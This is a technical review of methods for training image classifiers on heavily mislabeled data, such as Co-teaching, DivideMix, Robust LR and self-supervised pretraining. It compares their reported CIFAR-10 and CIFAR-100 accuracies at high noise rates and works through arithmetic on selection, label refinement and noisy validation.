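The second network may add so little partly because it becomes similar to the first. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small networks on MNIST and found that their outputs gradually converged under Co-teaching. Once the networks agree, training on each other's selected images is much the same as training on their own. Their variant, Co-teaching+, first discards every image on which the two networks make the same prediction, then applies small-loss selection and the exchange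 to the remaining images. This keeps the networks different, and Yu and colleagues report better accuracy than with Co-teaching.

Patel and Sastry found the opposite on CIFAR-10 with 70 percent of the labels flipped, which equals about 78 percent replacement. Co-teaching reached 59.0 percent accuracy and Co-teaching+ only 37.7 percent. When they extended training to 500 epochs, Co-teaching stayed near 58 percent while Co-teaching+ fell to 28.2 percent. After the first few epochs, Co-teaching+ selected only about 3,000 images per epoch, and they suspect that many of these have wrong labels because the networks disagree about them.

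### Dependence on the noise rate

Co-teaching requires the user to specify how many labels to drop. Han and colleagues tested what happens when this number is wrong, using MNIST with 50 percent symmetric noise. The second and third columns contain calculated values.

| Drop rate relative to the noise rate | Images dropped | Most that can be correct among those kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
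| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 75.9% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 80% | 82.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 91.3% |
| 1.25 | 62.5% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 79.4% |

If the drop rate is below the noise rate, even a perfect selector keeps some wrong labels. If the two rates are equal, only a perfect selector removes every wrong label. A somewhat higher drop rate allows for some mistakes, which probably explains why accuracy rises by another 7 points.

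Han and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls at a drop factor of 1.5 because too little training data remains. But a quarter of MNIST is 15,000 images, which should be plenty for learning ten digits if the sample is representative. It seems more likely that the selected images were not representative. A network that had learned eight digits almost perfectly and never saw the other two would score close to 79.4 percent. With 45 percent pair-flip noise, the same drop factor gave 69.5 percent, which would fit a network that had learned seven digits. Han and colleagues do not report accuracy by digit, so this is a guess.

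Either way, the best setting differed from the true noise rate, and finding it required clean test labels. Someone with only noisy data has to estimate the noise rate and then guess how far above it to go. Patel and Sastry set Co-teaching's assumed noise rate to 50 percent when the true rate was 70 percent, and its accuracy fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that setting, Co-teaching selects half the examples when only 30 percent have correct labels, so at least two in five of the selected labels must be wrong.

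Co-teaching can discard too many images even when the noise rate is stated correctly. Patel and Sastry supplied the rate for 40 percent asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, which makes only 20 percent of all labels wrong. Co-teaching therefore kept 60 percent of the images and discarded at least a quarter of the correct labels. The two conventions for symmetric noise cause a smaller mismatch. If 80 percent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced with random ones, only 72 percent of all labels are wrong, so a user who enters 80 percent drops 1.11 times as many images as there are wrong labels.

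Patel and Sastry propose a selection rule that doesn't need the noise rate. For each class in a mini-batch, their method keeps the images for which the network's probability for that label is at least one standard deviation above the average. At 70 percent flip noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 59.5 percent accuracy, about the same as Co-teaching given the true rate. In the asymmetric case, it ended up keeping about 80 percent of the images and reached 70.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 percent for Co-teaching.

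### Why selection runs short at 80 and 90 percent

Li and colleagues' DivideMix paper tested Co-teaching+ on CIFAR-10 at much higher noise levels, using replacement noise. The table compares their results with those of ordinary training.

| Labels replaced | Ordinary, best | Co-teaching+, best | Ordinary, last | Co-teaching+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.9% | 67.4% | 26.1% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 16.8% | 30.1% |

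Selection improved the last accuracy by 19 and 13 points but the best accuracy by only about 5, so the network learned little more than it does at the peak of ordinary training. Selection slowed memorization but did not stop it, since accuracy still fell by about 20 points from best to last. ELR+, which keeps every image in training, beat Co-teaching+'s best accuracy by 24 points at 80 percent noise and by 27 at 90 percent.

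Part of the problem is that few labels are correct. With 90 percent of the 50,000 labels replaced, 9,500 are correct, so even a perfect selector would discard the other 40,500 images.

A real selector does worse, because it is only as good as the network behind it. Suppose that a network selects the images whose label matches its own prediction, which is close to what small-loss selection does. Suppose also that it is as accurate as ordinary training at its peak, and that it has not memorized anything yet, so that its mistakes are unrelated to the random labels. The last two columns then follow by arithmetic:

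| Labels replaced | Correct labels available | Network accuracy | Images selected | Correct among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27,500 | 79.4% | 22,350 | 98% |
| 80% | 14,000 | 62.9% | 10,290 | 86% |
| 90% | 9,500 | 42.7% | 6,635 | 61% |

At 50 percent noise, nearly all the selected labels are correct, and the network selects most of the correct labels in the training set. At 90 percent noise, selection still raises the share of correct labels from 19 to 61 percent, but it misses more than half of the correct labels and leaves over 43,000 images unused.

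The errors that remain are also worse than the original ones. A wrong label is selected only if it happens to match a mistake the network already makes, as when the network takes a cat for a dog and the cat's random label is "dog". The original errors were random and would have averaged out, but the remaining ones depend on the image and confirm the network's mistakes. A second network can correct them only where its own mistakes are different.

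Liu and colleagues also object that the selected images tend to be the easy ones, on which the network's output is already close to the label. These images produce small gradients, so learning is slow, and they may not be varied enough to teach the network about harder images. DivideMix avoids much of this problem by keeping the rejected images as unlabeled data.

### Recent selection methods

Selection methods have improved a good deal since 2019. Ji and colleagues report that Jump-teaching, their single-network method, reaches 84.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent symmetric noise. They don't give a formula for the noise, but they describe labels as flipped uniformly across all classes and follow the setup of DivideMix, which suggests the replacement convention. Their 27.3 percent accuracy for ordinary training also suggests replacement, which leaves 28 percent of labels correct,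 while the flip convention leaves only 20 percent correct.

Jump-teaching replaces the second network with an earlier state of the same one. At each step, the network selects the images in the batch whose labels look correct and stores that selection. It then updates its weights using a selection stored in an earlier epoch. Ji and colleagues found that one network's selections from different epochs overlap much less than the simultaneous selections of two Co-teaching networks, which makes the network's own past a better source of disagreement than a second network. In a test at 80 percent noise with ordinary small-loss selection, exchanging selections between two networks worked only slightly better than training one network on its own current selections, while using selections from an earlier epoch helped much more.

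Jump-teaching also judges labels differently from Co-teaching, which ranks the losses in a batch and therefore needs to know how many to keep. Jump-teaching gives each class a code, a fixed string of plus and minus ones, and trains an extra output layer to predict the code from the image. Each position in the code has its own loss. If the label is correct, these losses are all small once the network has learned the class. If the label is wrong, the losses are large only at the positions where the codes of the true class and the labeled class differ, so they vary widely. The method keeps an image if the variance of its losses is below a fixed threshold, or if the label matches the network's prediction, so it doesn't need to know the noise rate.

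Ji and colleagues also reran older methods with the same 18-layer network for 200 epochs. The best of these at 80 percent noise was FINE, a selection method from 2021.

| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6% | 62.4% | 27.3% |
| Co-teaching | 89.9% | 67.3% | 28.1% |
| Co-teaching+ | 88.1% | 61.8% | 22.3% |
| FINE | 90.2% | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| Jump-teaching | 94.8% | 92.2% | 84.1% |

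In these runs, Co-teaching at 80 percent noise was hardly better than doing nothing about the noise. But I would treat the figures for the older methods with some caution. Co-teaching+ scored 22.3 percent here, less than half the 45.5 percent last accuracy that Li and colleagues got at the same nominal noise level. The Co-teaching+ results vary by less than a point between repeated runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Differences in implementation or settings probably do, and could affect the other rows too.

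Jump-teaching's lead also shrinks on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise, it scored 40.0 percent, 16 points above the next-best selection method in the comparison but well below the 58.2 percent Liu and colleagues reported for ELR+. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, Ji and colleagues report 92.9 percent for DivideMix, almost 9 points more than Jump-teaching.

Ji and colleagues report no result for Jump-teaching alone at 90 percent noise. They instead added its delayed selection decisions to DivideMix, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.4 to 77.7 percent, averaged over the last ten epochs.

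## DivideMix and semi-supervised relabeling

At 90 percent noise, small-loss selection leaves most of the training images unused. DivideMix, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, discards suspect labels but keeps the images. It trains two networks, which predict new labels for these images and then learn from the predictions. With 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced, DivideMix reached a best accuracy of 93.2 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for Co-teaching+.

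Semi-supervised learning trains a network on labeled and unlabeled examples together. It works because unlabeled photographs still show which images resemble each other, so a network that recognizes some cats can extend the label to similar pictures. Relabeling replaces suspect labels with the network's own predictions, which may also be wrong.

### Splitting the training set

DivideMix builds on M-correction, a single-network method from *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019). M-correction fits two overlapping curves to the losses, one for correctly labeled images and one for mislabeled ones, and uses them to estimate the probability that each label is wrong. The network then trains on a blend of the label and its own prediction. M-correction also uses mixup.

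DivideMix trains two 18-layer ResNets for 300 epochs, as follows:

1. Train both networks in the ordinary way on all the noisy labels, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100. This warm-up stops before the networks have memorized much.
2. At the start of each later epoch, compute each network's loss on every training image and fit a mixture of two bell curves (Gaussians) to these losses.
3. For each image, compute w, the probability that its loss belongs to the curve with the smaller average. DivideMix treats w as the probability that the label is correct.
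4. Put the images with w of at least 0.5 in a labeled set. Put the rest in an unlabeled set and ignore their labels.
5. Train each network on the split made from the other network's losses.

For example, an image has a w of 0.75 if the small-loss curve is three times as high as the large-loss curve at that image's loss. DivideMix fits the curves to the data, so unlike Co-teaching, it doesn't need a preset number of labels to drop. Li and colleagues chose bell curves because the beta distributions in M-correction tended to come out too flat and failed on asymmetric noise.

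As in Co-teaching, the exchange in the last step lets each network filter out wrong labels that the other has started to memorize.

### Refined and guessed labels

Images in the labeled set don't simply keep their labels. DivideMix first makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image and averages the network's predictions for them. It then computes

refined label = w × y + (1 − w) × p

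where y is the given label, p is the average prediction, and w comes from the other network. Next it sharpens the result by squaring each class's probability and rescaling the squares to add up to one, which makes the leading class more dominant.

Suppose that a picture of a cat has the label "dog", and that the other network gives this label a w of 0.65. The network in training considers the picture 80 percent likely to be a cat. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and are percentages:

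| | Cat | Dog | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label y | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Prediction p | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Refined label | 28 | 68.5 | 3.5 |
| After sharpening | 14.3 | 85.7 | 0.03 |

The network still trains mainly toward "dog", though less strongly than before. Refinement weakens labels that the network disagrees with, but it can't change the leading class of any image in the labeled set, because the given label keeps a share of at least w, and w is at least half. If the same picture had the correct label, "cat", the same w and p would give a sharpened label of 99.8 percent cat.

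DivideMix can overturn a label only if it puts the image in the unlabeled set. If w had been 0.3, DivideMix would have discarded the label "dog" and averaged the two networks' predictions. If one network gave 80 percent to cat and 10 percent to dog, and the other gave 60 percent to cat and 20 percent to dog, the average would be 70 percent cat and 15 percent dog. Sharpening would then raise cat to about 95 percent and lower dog to about 4 percent.

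### Training on the new labels

DivideMix trains on these labels with a modified version of MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that Berthelot and colleagues published in 2019. MixMatch trains a network to make the same prediction for altered copies of an image, to be confident about unlabeled images, and to change its predictions gradually between one image and another. Mixup encourages these gradual changes by blending each image with a randomly chosen one, from either set, and blending their labels in the same proportions. The first image always gets at least half the weight, and its average weight is about 64 percent, calculated from the settings Li and colleagues used.

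The total loss has three parts:

total loss = cross-entropy on the labeled set + λ × squared error on the unlabeled set + balance penalty

The squared error between the network's probabilities and the guessed label is at most 2 per image, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a confidently wrong guess does less damage. The weight λ determines how much the unlabeled images count.

The balance penalty prevents the networks from collapsing into putting every image in one class. If both networks classified every image as a cat, all the guessed labels would be "cat", and the networks' predictions would match them perfectly. Li and colleagues note that heavy noise encourages this collapse. The penalty measures how far the network's average prediction over a batch is from equal shares for all classes. With ten classes, it is zero when the average prediction gives each class 10 percent, and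 works out to about 0.37 when the average gives cats 50 percent and splits the rest evenly.

For test images, DivideMix averages the predictions of the two networks.

### Results at 80 and 90 percent noise

Li and colleagues compared DivideMix with several older methods, using the same kind of network and replacement noise. The figures are best accuracies except in the last column.

| Dataset and labels replaced | Ordinary training | Mixup only | M-correction | DivideMix | DivideMix, last |
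|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9% | 71.6% | 86.8% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 42.7% | 52.2% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9% | 30.8% | 48.2% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 24.3% | 31.5% | 31.0% |

DivideMix's accuracy falls by less than a point between its best and last epochs, so memorization is no longer the main problem. M-correction also stays close to its peak on CIFAR-10, and it achieves most of the improvement over ordinary training.

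The results on CIFAR-100 are much lower, even though the correct label's margin over each wrong label is the same. At 90 percent replacement, the correct label is about twelve times as common as any particular wrong one, a better ratio than on CIFAR-10. But this replacement rate works out to only about 55 correctly labeled images per class, compared with 950 on CIFAR-10, so the networks have far fewer examples of each class to learn from.

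Li and colleagues also tested DivideMix under the flip convention, and the definition of noise made a large difference on CIFAR-10. With 80 percent of the labels flipped to a wrong class, accuracy was 79.8 percent, more than 13 points lower than with 80 percent replaced. Flipping 80 percent of ten-class labels is equivalent to replacing 89 percent of them, and the result is close to the 76.0 percent that DivideMix reached at 90 percent replacement. With 100 classes, an 80 percent flip is equivalent to 80.8 percent replacement, and accuracy was barely different, at 60.0 percent with flipping and 60.2 percent with replacement.

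### Which parts matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of DivideMix one at a time. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Version | 80% noise, best | 90% noise, best | 90% noise, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 93.2% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| Only one of the two networks used for testing | 93.0% | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| No co-training (a single network) | 92.6% | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| No input augmentation | 92.2% | 73.9% | 73.0% |
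| No label refinement | 93.0% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| A single network's own split with the original MixMatch | 89.7% | 70.1% | 68.6% |

At 90 percent noise, the simplest version of DivideMix scores 27 points more than ordinary training, and all the additions together bring another 6. Co-training with a second network adds only 1.2 points when one network makes the test predictions. Label refinement hardly matters at 80 percent noise but adds 2.3 points at 90, which Li and colleagues attribute to the larger number of wrong labels that end up in the labeled set. They call sharpening essential but give no figures without it, and they do not test the method without the balance penalty.

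The main gain seems to come from semi-supervised training itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *SemiNLL*, tested this more directly by holding the selection rule fixed and changing what happened to the rejected images. Their rule kept a label only if it matched the network's top prediction. On CIFAR-10 with 80 percent of labels replaced, they found:

| Treatment of the rejected images | Accuracy |
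|---|---|
| Discarded | 49.1% |
| Kept, with temporal ensembling | 49.1% |
| Kept, with MixMatch | 88.8% |
| Kept, with pseudo-labeling and mixup | 90.3% |

Temporal ensembling only trains the network to stay consistent with its own earlier predictions, and it brought no improvement. The two successful methods also use mixup and train the network to make confident predictions. Some of the 40-point gain may therefore come from mixup on the images that passed selection, but keeping the rejected images without these techniques did not help.

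Wang and colleagues also ran DivideMix and got 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise, averaged over five runs. This confirms that the method works, but it is 3.6 points below the last accuracy that Li and colleagues reported. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where DivideMix scored 43.3 percent instead of 59.6. On CIFAR-10, M-correction had a larger gap than DivideMix, scoring 70.6 percent instead of 86.6. These runs aren't exact replications, because Wang and colleagues used a 13-layer convolutional network instead of an 18-layer ResNet. They also did not test 90 percent noise.

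They also found that DivideMix improves if it updates the split before every batch instead of once per epoch. At 80 percent noise, this raised accuracy to 91.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 58.1 percent on CIFAR-100. With the original schedule, an image placed in the wrong set stays there for the whole epoch, and the networks keep learning from the mistake.

### Confirmation bias

When a network trains on its own wrong predictions, it becomes more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias. For example, both networks might assign a picture of a cat a 60 percent probability of being a dog and a 40 percent probability of being a cat. Sharpening turns this into a guessed label of 69 percent dog. If the networks learn each guessed label exactly, the next one will be 84 percent dog and the one after that 96 percent, even though the networks have received no new evidence.

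In practice, other images counteract such a mistake, and the two networks may disagree. But Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that confirmation bias dominates DivideMix at 90 percent noise. They tracked the predictions for every CIFAR-10 training image during training. The predictions matched only a small fraction of the wrong labels, so DivideMix had largely avoided memorization. But for a large share of the images, the networks had replaced the wrong label with another wrong one, and this share stayed large throughout training.

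Chen and colleagues' own method, Robust LR, keeps all the labels and applies the refinement formula to the whole training set, with p now the sharpened average prediction of both networks. For an image with a w of 0.2, the refined label is 20 percent the given label and 80 percent the networks' prediction. A confident prediction can therefore outweigh the given label, but the given label still contributes. This preserves some of the information in correct labels that the mixture wrongly identifies as noisy.

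Robust LR also computes losses and predictions on lightly cropped and flipped images, but trains on strongly altered versions of the same images, with changed colors, distorted shapes and blanked-out squares. The network therefore has to give the same answer on a hard version of an image as it gave on an easy one.

With 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced, Robust LR averaged 92.8 percent accuracy over three runs, both at its best epoch and at the end of training. This was about 17 points higher than DivideMix. At 80 percent noise, it averaged 94.3 percent. Keeping the labels explains only part of the improvement, since AugDesc, a 2021 method with the same strong image augmentations, had already reached 89.6 percent at 90 percent noise.

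Chen and colleagues also removed each part in turn at 90 percent noise:

| Version of Robust LR | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Single network | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Equal weights for label and prediction | 87.6% | 31.1% |
| Either the label or the prediction, never a blend | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Weak image alterations only | 48.7% | 24.3% |

Here a second network adds 10 points, far more than in DivideMix. The large drops from best to last accuracy also show that relabeling can easily become unstable at this noise level. In the version without blending, the mixture model sometimes failed and classified more than 95 percent of the labels as probably correct, so the network trained on nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues say that more tuning would stabilize this version, so its last accuracy exaggerates the benefit of blending.

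When the mixture works, it estimates the noise rate well. At the end of training with the full method, it marked 70 percent of the labels as probably wrong at 80 percent noise, where 72 percent were actually wrong. At 90 percent noise, it marked 78 percent, and 81 percent were wrong.

### Outside information and tuning

The published DivideMix results still rely on some information that a person with only noisy data might not have:

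- Li and colleagues chose the weight λ for each experiment from four values, using a small validation set. On CIFAR-10 they used 25 at 80 percent noise and 50 at 90 percent.
- They raised the threshold for w from 0.5 to 0.6 at 90 percent noise, which requires knowing that the noise is that heavy.
- The balance penalty assumes that all classes are equally common. This is true of CIFAR-10, but on an unbalanced dataset the penalty would push the predictions toward the wrong proportions.

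Li and colleagues do not say whether the validation labels were clean. The difference is important at 90 percent noise, where the 50,000 training labels carry only as much information as about 795 clean ones. A thousand clean validation labels would carry more information than the entire training set, although choosing among four values of λ uses very little of it.

Clean labels aren't strictly necessary for tuning, however. Chen and colleagues set aside 5,000 images with noisy labels and used those to choose the settings for Robust LR. This can work because random noise lowers the measured accuracy of every classifier in the same way. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, its accuracy on labels with replacement noise is, on average,

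noisy accuracy = r/K + (1 − r) × a

A redrawn label matches the classifier's prediction with probability 1/K, whatever the prediction is, and an unchanged label matches it with probability a, the classifier's true accuracy. The more accurate of two classifiers therefore also has the higher expected accuracy on the noisy labels. With ten classes and 90 percent noise, a classifier with 92.8 percent true accuracy would be expected to match 18.3 percent of the noisy labels, and one with 76.0 percent would be expected to match 16.6 percent.

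At 90 percent noise, true differences in accuracy shrink by a factor of ten when measured on noisy labels, but the random error does not. With 5,000 validation labels, a measured accuracy near 18 percent has a standard error of about 0.54 points, which works out to about 5 points of true accuracy. Reducing the error in true accuracy to 1 point would take about 150,000 noisy labels, three times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. At 80 percent noise, the standard error in true accuracy with 5,000 labels is about 3 points.

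Comparing two classifiers on the same images is somewhat easier, because only the images they disagree on affect the result. If they disagree on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference at 90 percent noise is at most about 2.4 points of true accuracy (arithmetic). Noisy validation can show that a setting has made training collapse, but it can't reliably distinguish settings that differ by a point or two. That may be enough for Robust LR, which uses just two groups of settings on CIFAR, one for light noise and one for heavy noise. The heavy-noise settings sharpen predictions more and give the balance penalty five times the weight.

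For a balanced two-class task with 90 percent of labels redrawn, an estimate of true accuracy from 5,000 validation labels would, by my calculation, have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Validating on noisy labels also works only if the label errors are random and the validation images are not used in training. If the errors follow a pattern, a classifier that has learned the pattern will score higher on the noisy labels than one that has learned the true classes, so tuning would favor the wrong classifier.

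### Recent results

Accuracy at 90 percent noise has not risen steadily since 2020. *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, from May 2026, reports the highest average over five noise settings on CIFAR-10 among the methods it compares, but its 88.2 percent accuracy at 90 percent noise is lower than the 92.8 percent Robust LR reached in 2023. The paper's other figures imply an accuracy of about 94.2 percent at 80 percent noise, almost the same as Robust LR's. A method can also fail abruptly between the two noise levels. In the same comparison, PSSCL was one of the strongest competitors at 80 percent noise but reached only 62.8 percent accuracy at 90 percent.

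HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Cifar 10 With Noisy* lists an even higher figure for SSR, a method from 2021, with 95.6 percent accuracy at 80 percent noise and 95.2 percent at 90 percent noise. Leaderboards like this copy results from papers with different networks and settings, so the ranking is only a rough guide. If the SSR figures hold up, going from 72 to 81 percent wrong labels lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

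Methods that change only the loss function remain far behind DivideMix. *ε-Softmax* (2025) reports 59.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent symmetric noise for its best combination of losses. ANTIDOTE, the method in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, improves on this by 1.7 points. DivideMix reached 79.8 percent under the harder flip convention, so a large gap remains even if both papers used that convention. Part of the gap may come from the networks, since the *ε-Softmax* network reached only 91.4 percent on clean labels. *ε-Softmax* also includes a version that adds sample selection, predicted labels and mixup, for comparison with methods like DivideMix.

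Some recent work tries to remove the need for tuning. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CA2C*, argue that existing methods depend on noise rates, thresholds or clean subsets that are usually unavailable. Their method trains two networks on different kinds of label. The first learns from a record of the two classes that the second has rated most likely for each image. The second learns which classes an image does not belong to, using the classes that the first rates least likely. After the warm-up, the algorithm no longer uses the given labels, so all its information from them comes from that early phase of training.

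On CIFAR-100 at 80 percent symmetric noise, CA2C reached 41.0 percent accuracy, only 0.2 points above the next-best method, ACT. DivideMix reached 29.0 percent and ordinary training 4.4 percent. These figures are for a seven-layer network without pretraining, which probably explains why DivideMix scores less than half of its original 60.2 percent. Sheng and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from earlier papers. They also show how CA2C's own settings, such as the number of candidate classes per image, affect clean test accuracy.

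Other methods use features that a network learned before it saw any of the noisy labels. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Label Diffusion Model for Learning from Noisy Labels*, make two altered versions of each image and use such features to find the training images most similar to each version. If the two groups of neighbors have similar labels, the method either keeps the given label or replaces it with the most common one among the neighbors. If the labels differ, it uses a blend of them. A diffusion model then learns to produce a label for an image by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step, moving away from the suspected wrong label.

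The choice of features makes a large difference to accuracy. Hou and colleagues focus on instance-dependent noise of 20 to 60 percent. At 60 percent noise, their method reached 76.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with features from a ResNet and 83.1 percent with features from ViT-L/14, a large image model pretrained on captioned pictures. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised accuracy from 55.7 to 69.6 percent. An older diffusion method gained only about 3 points on each dataset from using ViT-L/14. These results depend on the pretrained features as well as the method for handling noise, so they aren't directly comparable with those of DivideMix, whose networks learned CIFAR-10 from scratch.

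## Self-supervised features and how few labels CIFAR-10 needs

A network can learn to tell cats from trucks without labels by comparing images with each other. If it does this first, it relies much less on the noisy labels. With 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced, DivideMix, a method for training on noisy labels, reaches 76.0 percent accuracy from random starting weights. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast to Divide*, raised this to 93.6 percent by first training the networks on the same images without labels.

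### Learning features from images alone

This kind of pretraining is called self-supervised because the training task comes from the images themselves. Most of the work on CIFAR-10 uses SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or mirroring it or changing its colors, and trains a network to match copies of the same image.

A batch of M images gives 2M copies, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers, z. If copies i and j come from the same image, the loss for copy i is

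loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every copy except i. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and τ controls how much the most similar copies dominate the sum. This is the usual cross-entropy loss for identifying which of the other copies shows the same image as copy i. A batch of 1,024 images has 2,048 copies, so there are 2,047 to choose from.

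The network has to match the copies using features that survive cropping and recoloring, such as the outline of a wing or the texture of fur, because the copies' pixels differ. Different cats share many of these features, so the network tends to place pictures of cats close together, although no label grouped them during training.

### A better start for DivideMix

At 90 percent noise, the weakest step of DivideMix is its warm-up on all the noisy labels. The 2020 paper *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* also argues that this warm-up easily overfits when the noise is extreme.

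Zheltonozhskii and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with noisy labels. After each epoch of ordinary warm-up training, they measured how well the losses separated wrong labels from correct ones, and tested the quality of the features by training a linear classifier on them with clean labels. Both measures rose, peaked at about the same time and then fell as the network memorized its labels. The peaks were much lower at 90 percent noise than at 50 percent, so even a warm-up stopped at the best moment would produce poor features and separate the labels poorly.

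Contrast to Divide (C2D) runs SimCLR for 1,000 epochs and then applies an existing method for noisy labels. After one epoch of warm-up, both measures already exceeded the highest values that ordinary warm-up reached, so C2D could use a shorter warm-up of five epochs at every noise level.

They also trained DivideMix for longer and lowered its threshold for trusting a label from 0.5 to 0.03, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement. But ELR+ needed no new settings, and its final accuracy at 90 percent noise rose from 78.7 to 89.3 percent. (Liu and colleagues also give a figure of 75.2 percent for ELR+ at this noise level, which would make the gain larger.)

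Pretraining helps even when the later training does not correct for label noise. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, pretrained a 50-layer ResNet with SimCLR and then trained the whole network on noisy labels, using either ordinary or generalized cross-entropy. The generalized loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient for each label is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q at 0.5, the gradient for a label that the network considers 1 percent likely is a tenth as large as under ordinary cross-entropy.

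The table gives accuracies under replacement noise. The C2D and DivideMix figures are best accuracies. In the second and third rows of pretrained results, only the results for mixup, ELR+ or DivideMix are from Zheltonozhskii and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% | 90% | 95% | CIFAR-100, 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no pretraining | 62.9% | 42.7% | – | 19.9% | 10.1% | – |
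| DivideMix, no pretraining | 93.2% | 76.0% | – | 60.2% | 31.5% | – |
| SimCLR, then cross-entropy | 88.8% | 82.9% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 52.1% | 39.6% |
| SimCLR, then generalized cross-entropy | 90.9% | 88.5% | 83.8% | 63.3% | 55.9% | 45.7% |
| SimCLR, then cross-entropy with mixup | 91.3% | 87.5% | 74.0% | 61.4% | 55.5% | 43.6% |
| SimCLR, then ELR+ (C2D) | 93.7% | 89.9% | 83.2% | 64.7% | 55.1% | 44.1% |
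| SimCLR, then DivideMix (C2D) | 94.4% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 58.7% | 38.9% |

At 90 percent noise, a pretrained network with plain cross-entropy beats DivideMix without pretraining on both datasets. The networks differ in size, and Ghosh and Lan kept 1,000 clean images for validation, but neither difference easily explains a gain as large as 40 points over ordinary training. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) also tests pretraining separately from methods for handling noise, and reports that it consistently improves accuracy and the detection of wrong labels.

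Pretraining on labeled images from another dataset is less dependable. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, ELR+'s accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80 percent label noise fell from 60.8 to 48.6 percent, and DivideMix failed almost as soon as its warm-up ended. However, Ghosh and Lan got good results from a network pretrained on small ImageNet pictures, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the setup.

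### Later methods at 80 and 90 percent noise

*Manifold DivideMix* (Fooladgar, To and colleagues, 2023) also starts with contrastive pretraining, but uses one network instead of two. It discards the images whose features lie farthest from those of their neighbors, because they may belong to none of the classes. It then splits the rest by loss, as DivideMix does, and applies mixup to the network's internal features as well as to the images. It keeps the contrastive loss, which doesn't use labels, throughout training.

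The method reached 94.6 percent on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise and 93.7 percent at 90 percent noise. Fooladgar and colleagues call its result at 90 percent noise significantly better than those of earlier methods. It is 19.5 points above their figure for DivideMix and 5.6 above UNICON, neither of which pretrains this way. But it is only 0.5 points above *PropMix* (2021), which also starts with SimCLR, and 0.1 above C2D, which their comparison omits. Nearly all of the improvement at 90 percent noise therefore seems to come from the pretraining that the method shares with PropMix and C2D.

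By 2026, methods without pretraining did just as well at 80 percent noise. One is NegScale, which Fan and Li (2026) introduced in *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels*. When they trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent noise, the average similarity between the features of images of the same class fell from 0.94 to 0.63, while the similarity for unrelated classes, such as automobiles and frogs, hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.49. NegScale therefore pushes the features of unrelated classes toward perpendicular directions, and limits how similar two images of related classes can become if they also resemble unrelated ones. It needs a tree showing which classes are related, so it does use some outside information.

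Adding NegScale to Robust LR raised accuracy at 80 percent noise from 94.2 to 95.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 66.2 to 70.8 percent on CIFAR-100. ANNE, another recent method, scored slightly lower on CIFAR-10, at 95.3 percent, but higher on CIFAR-100, at 73.0 percent. DMLP scored 94.3 and 68.5 percent in the same comparison, but *Learning from Noisy Labels with Decoupled Meta Label Purifier* (2023) gives that method 1,000 clean images as well as SimCLR features. The comparison stops at 80 percent noise, where good methods still score about the same on CIFAR-10.

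### Simple classifiers on frozen features

In the experiments so far, the noisy labels could still change the pretrained features. A stricter test is to freeze the features and train only a linear classifier on them. Zhu and colleagues did this with features from SimCLR, from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. Accuracy depended on which features they used, but in all three cases it stayed nearly flat as they increased the symmetric noise.

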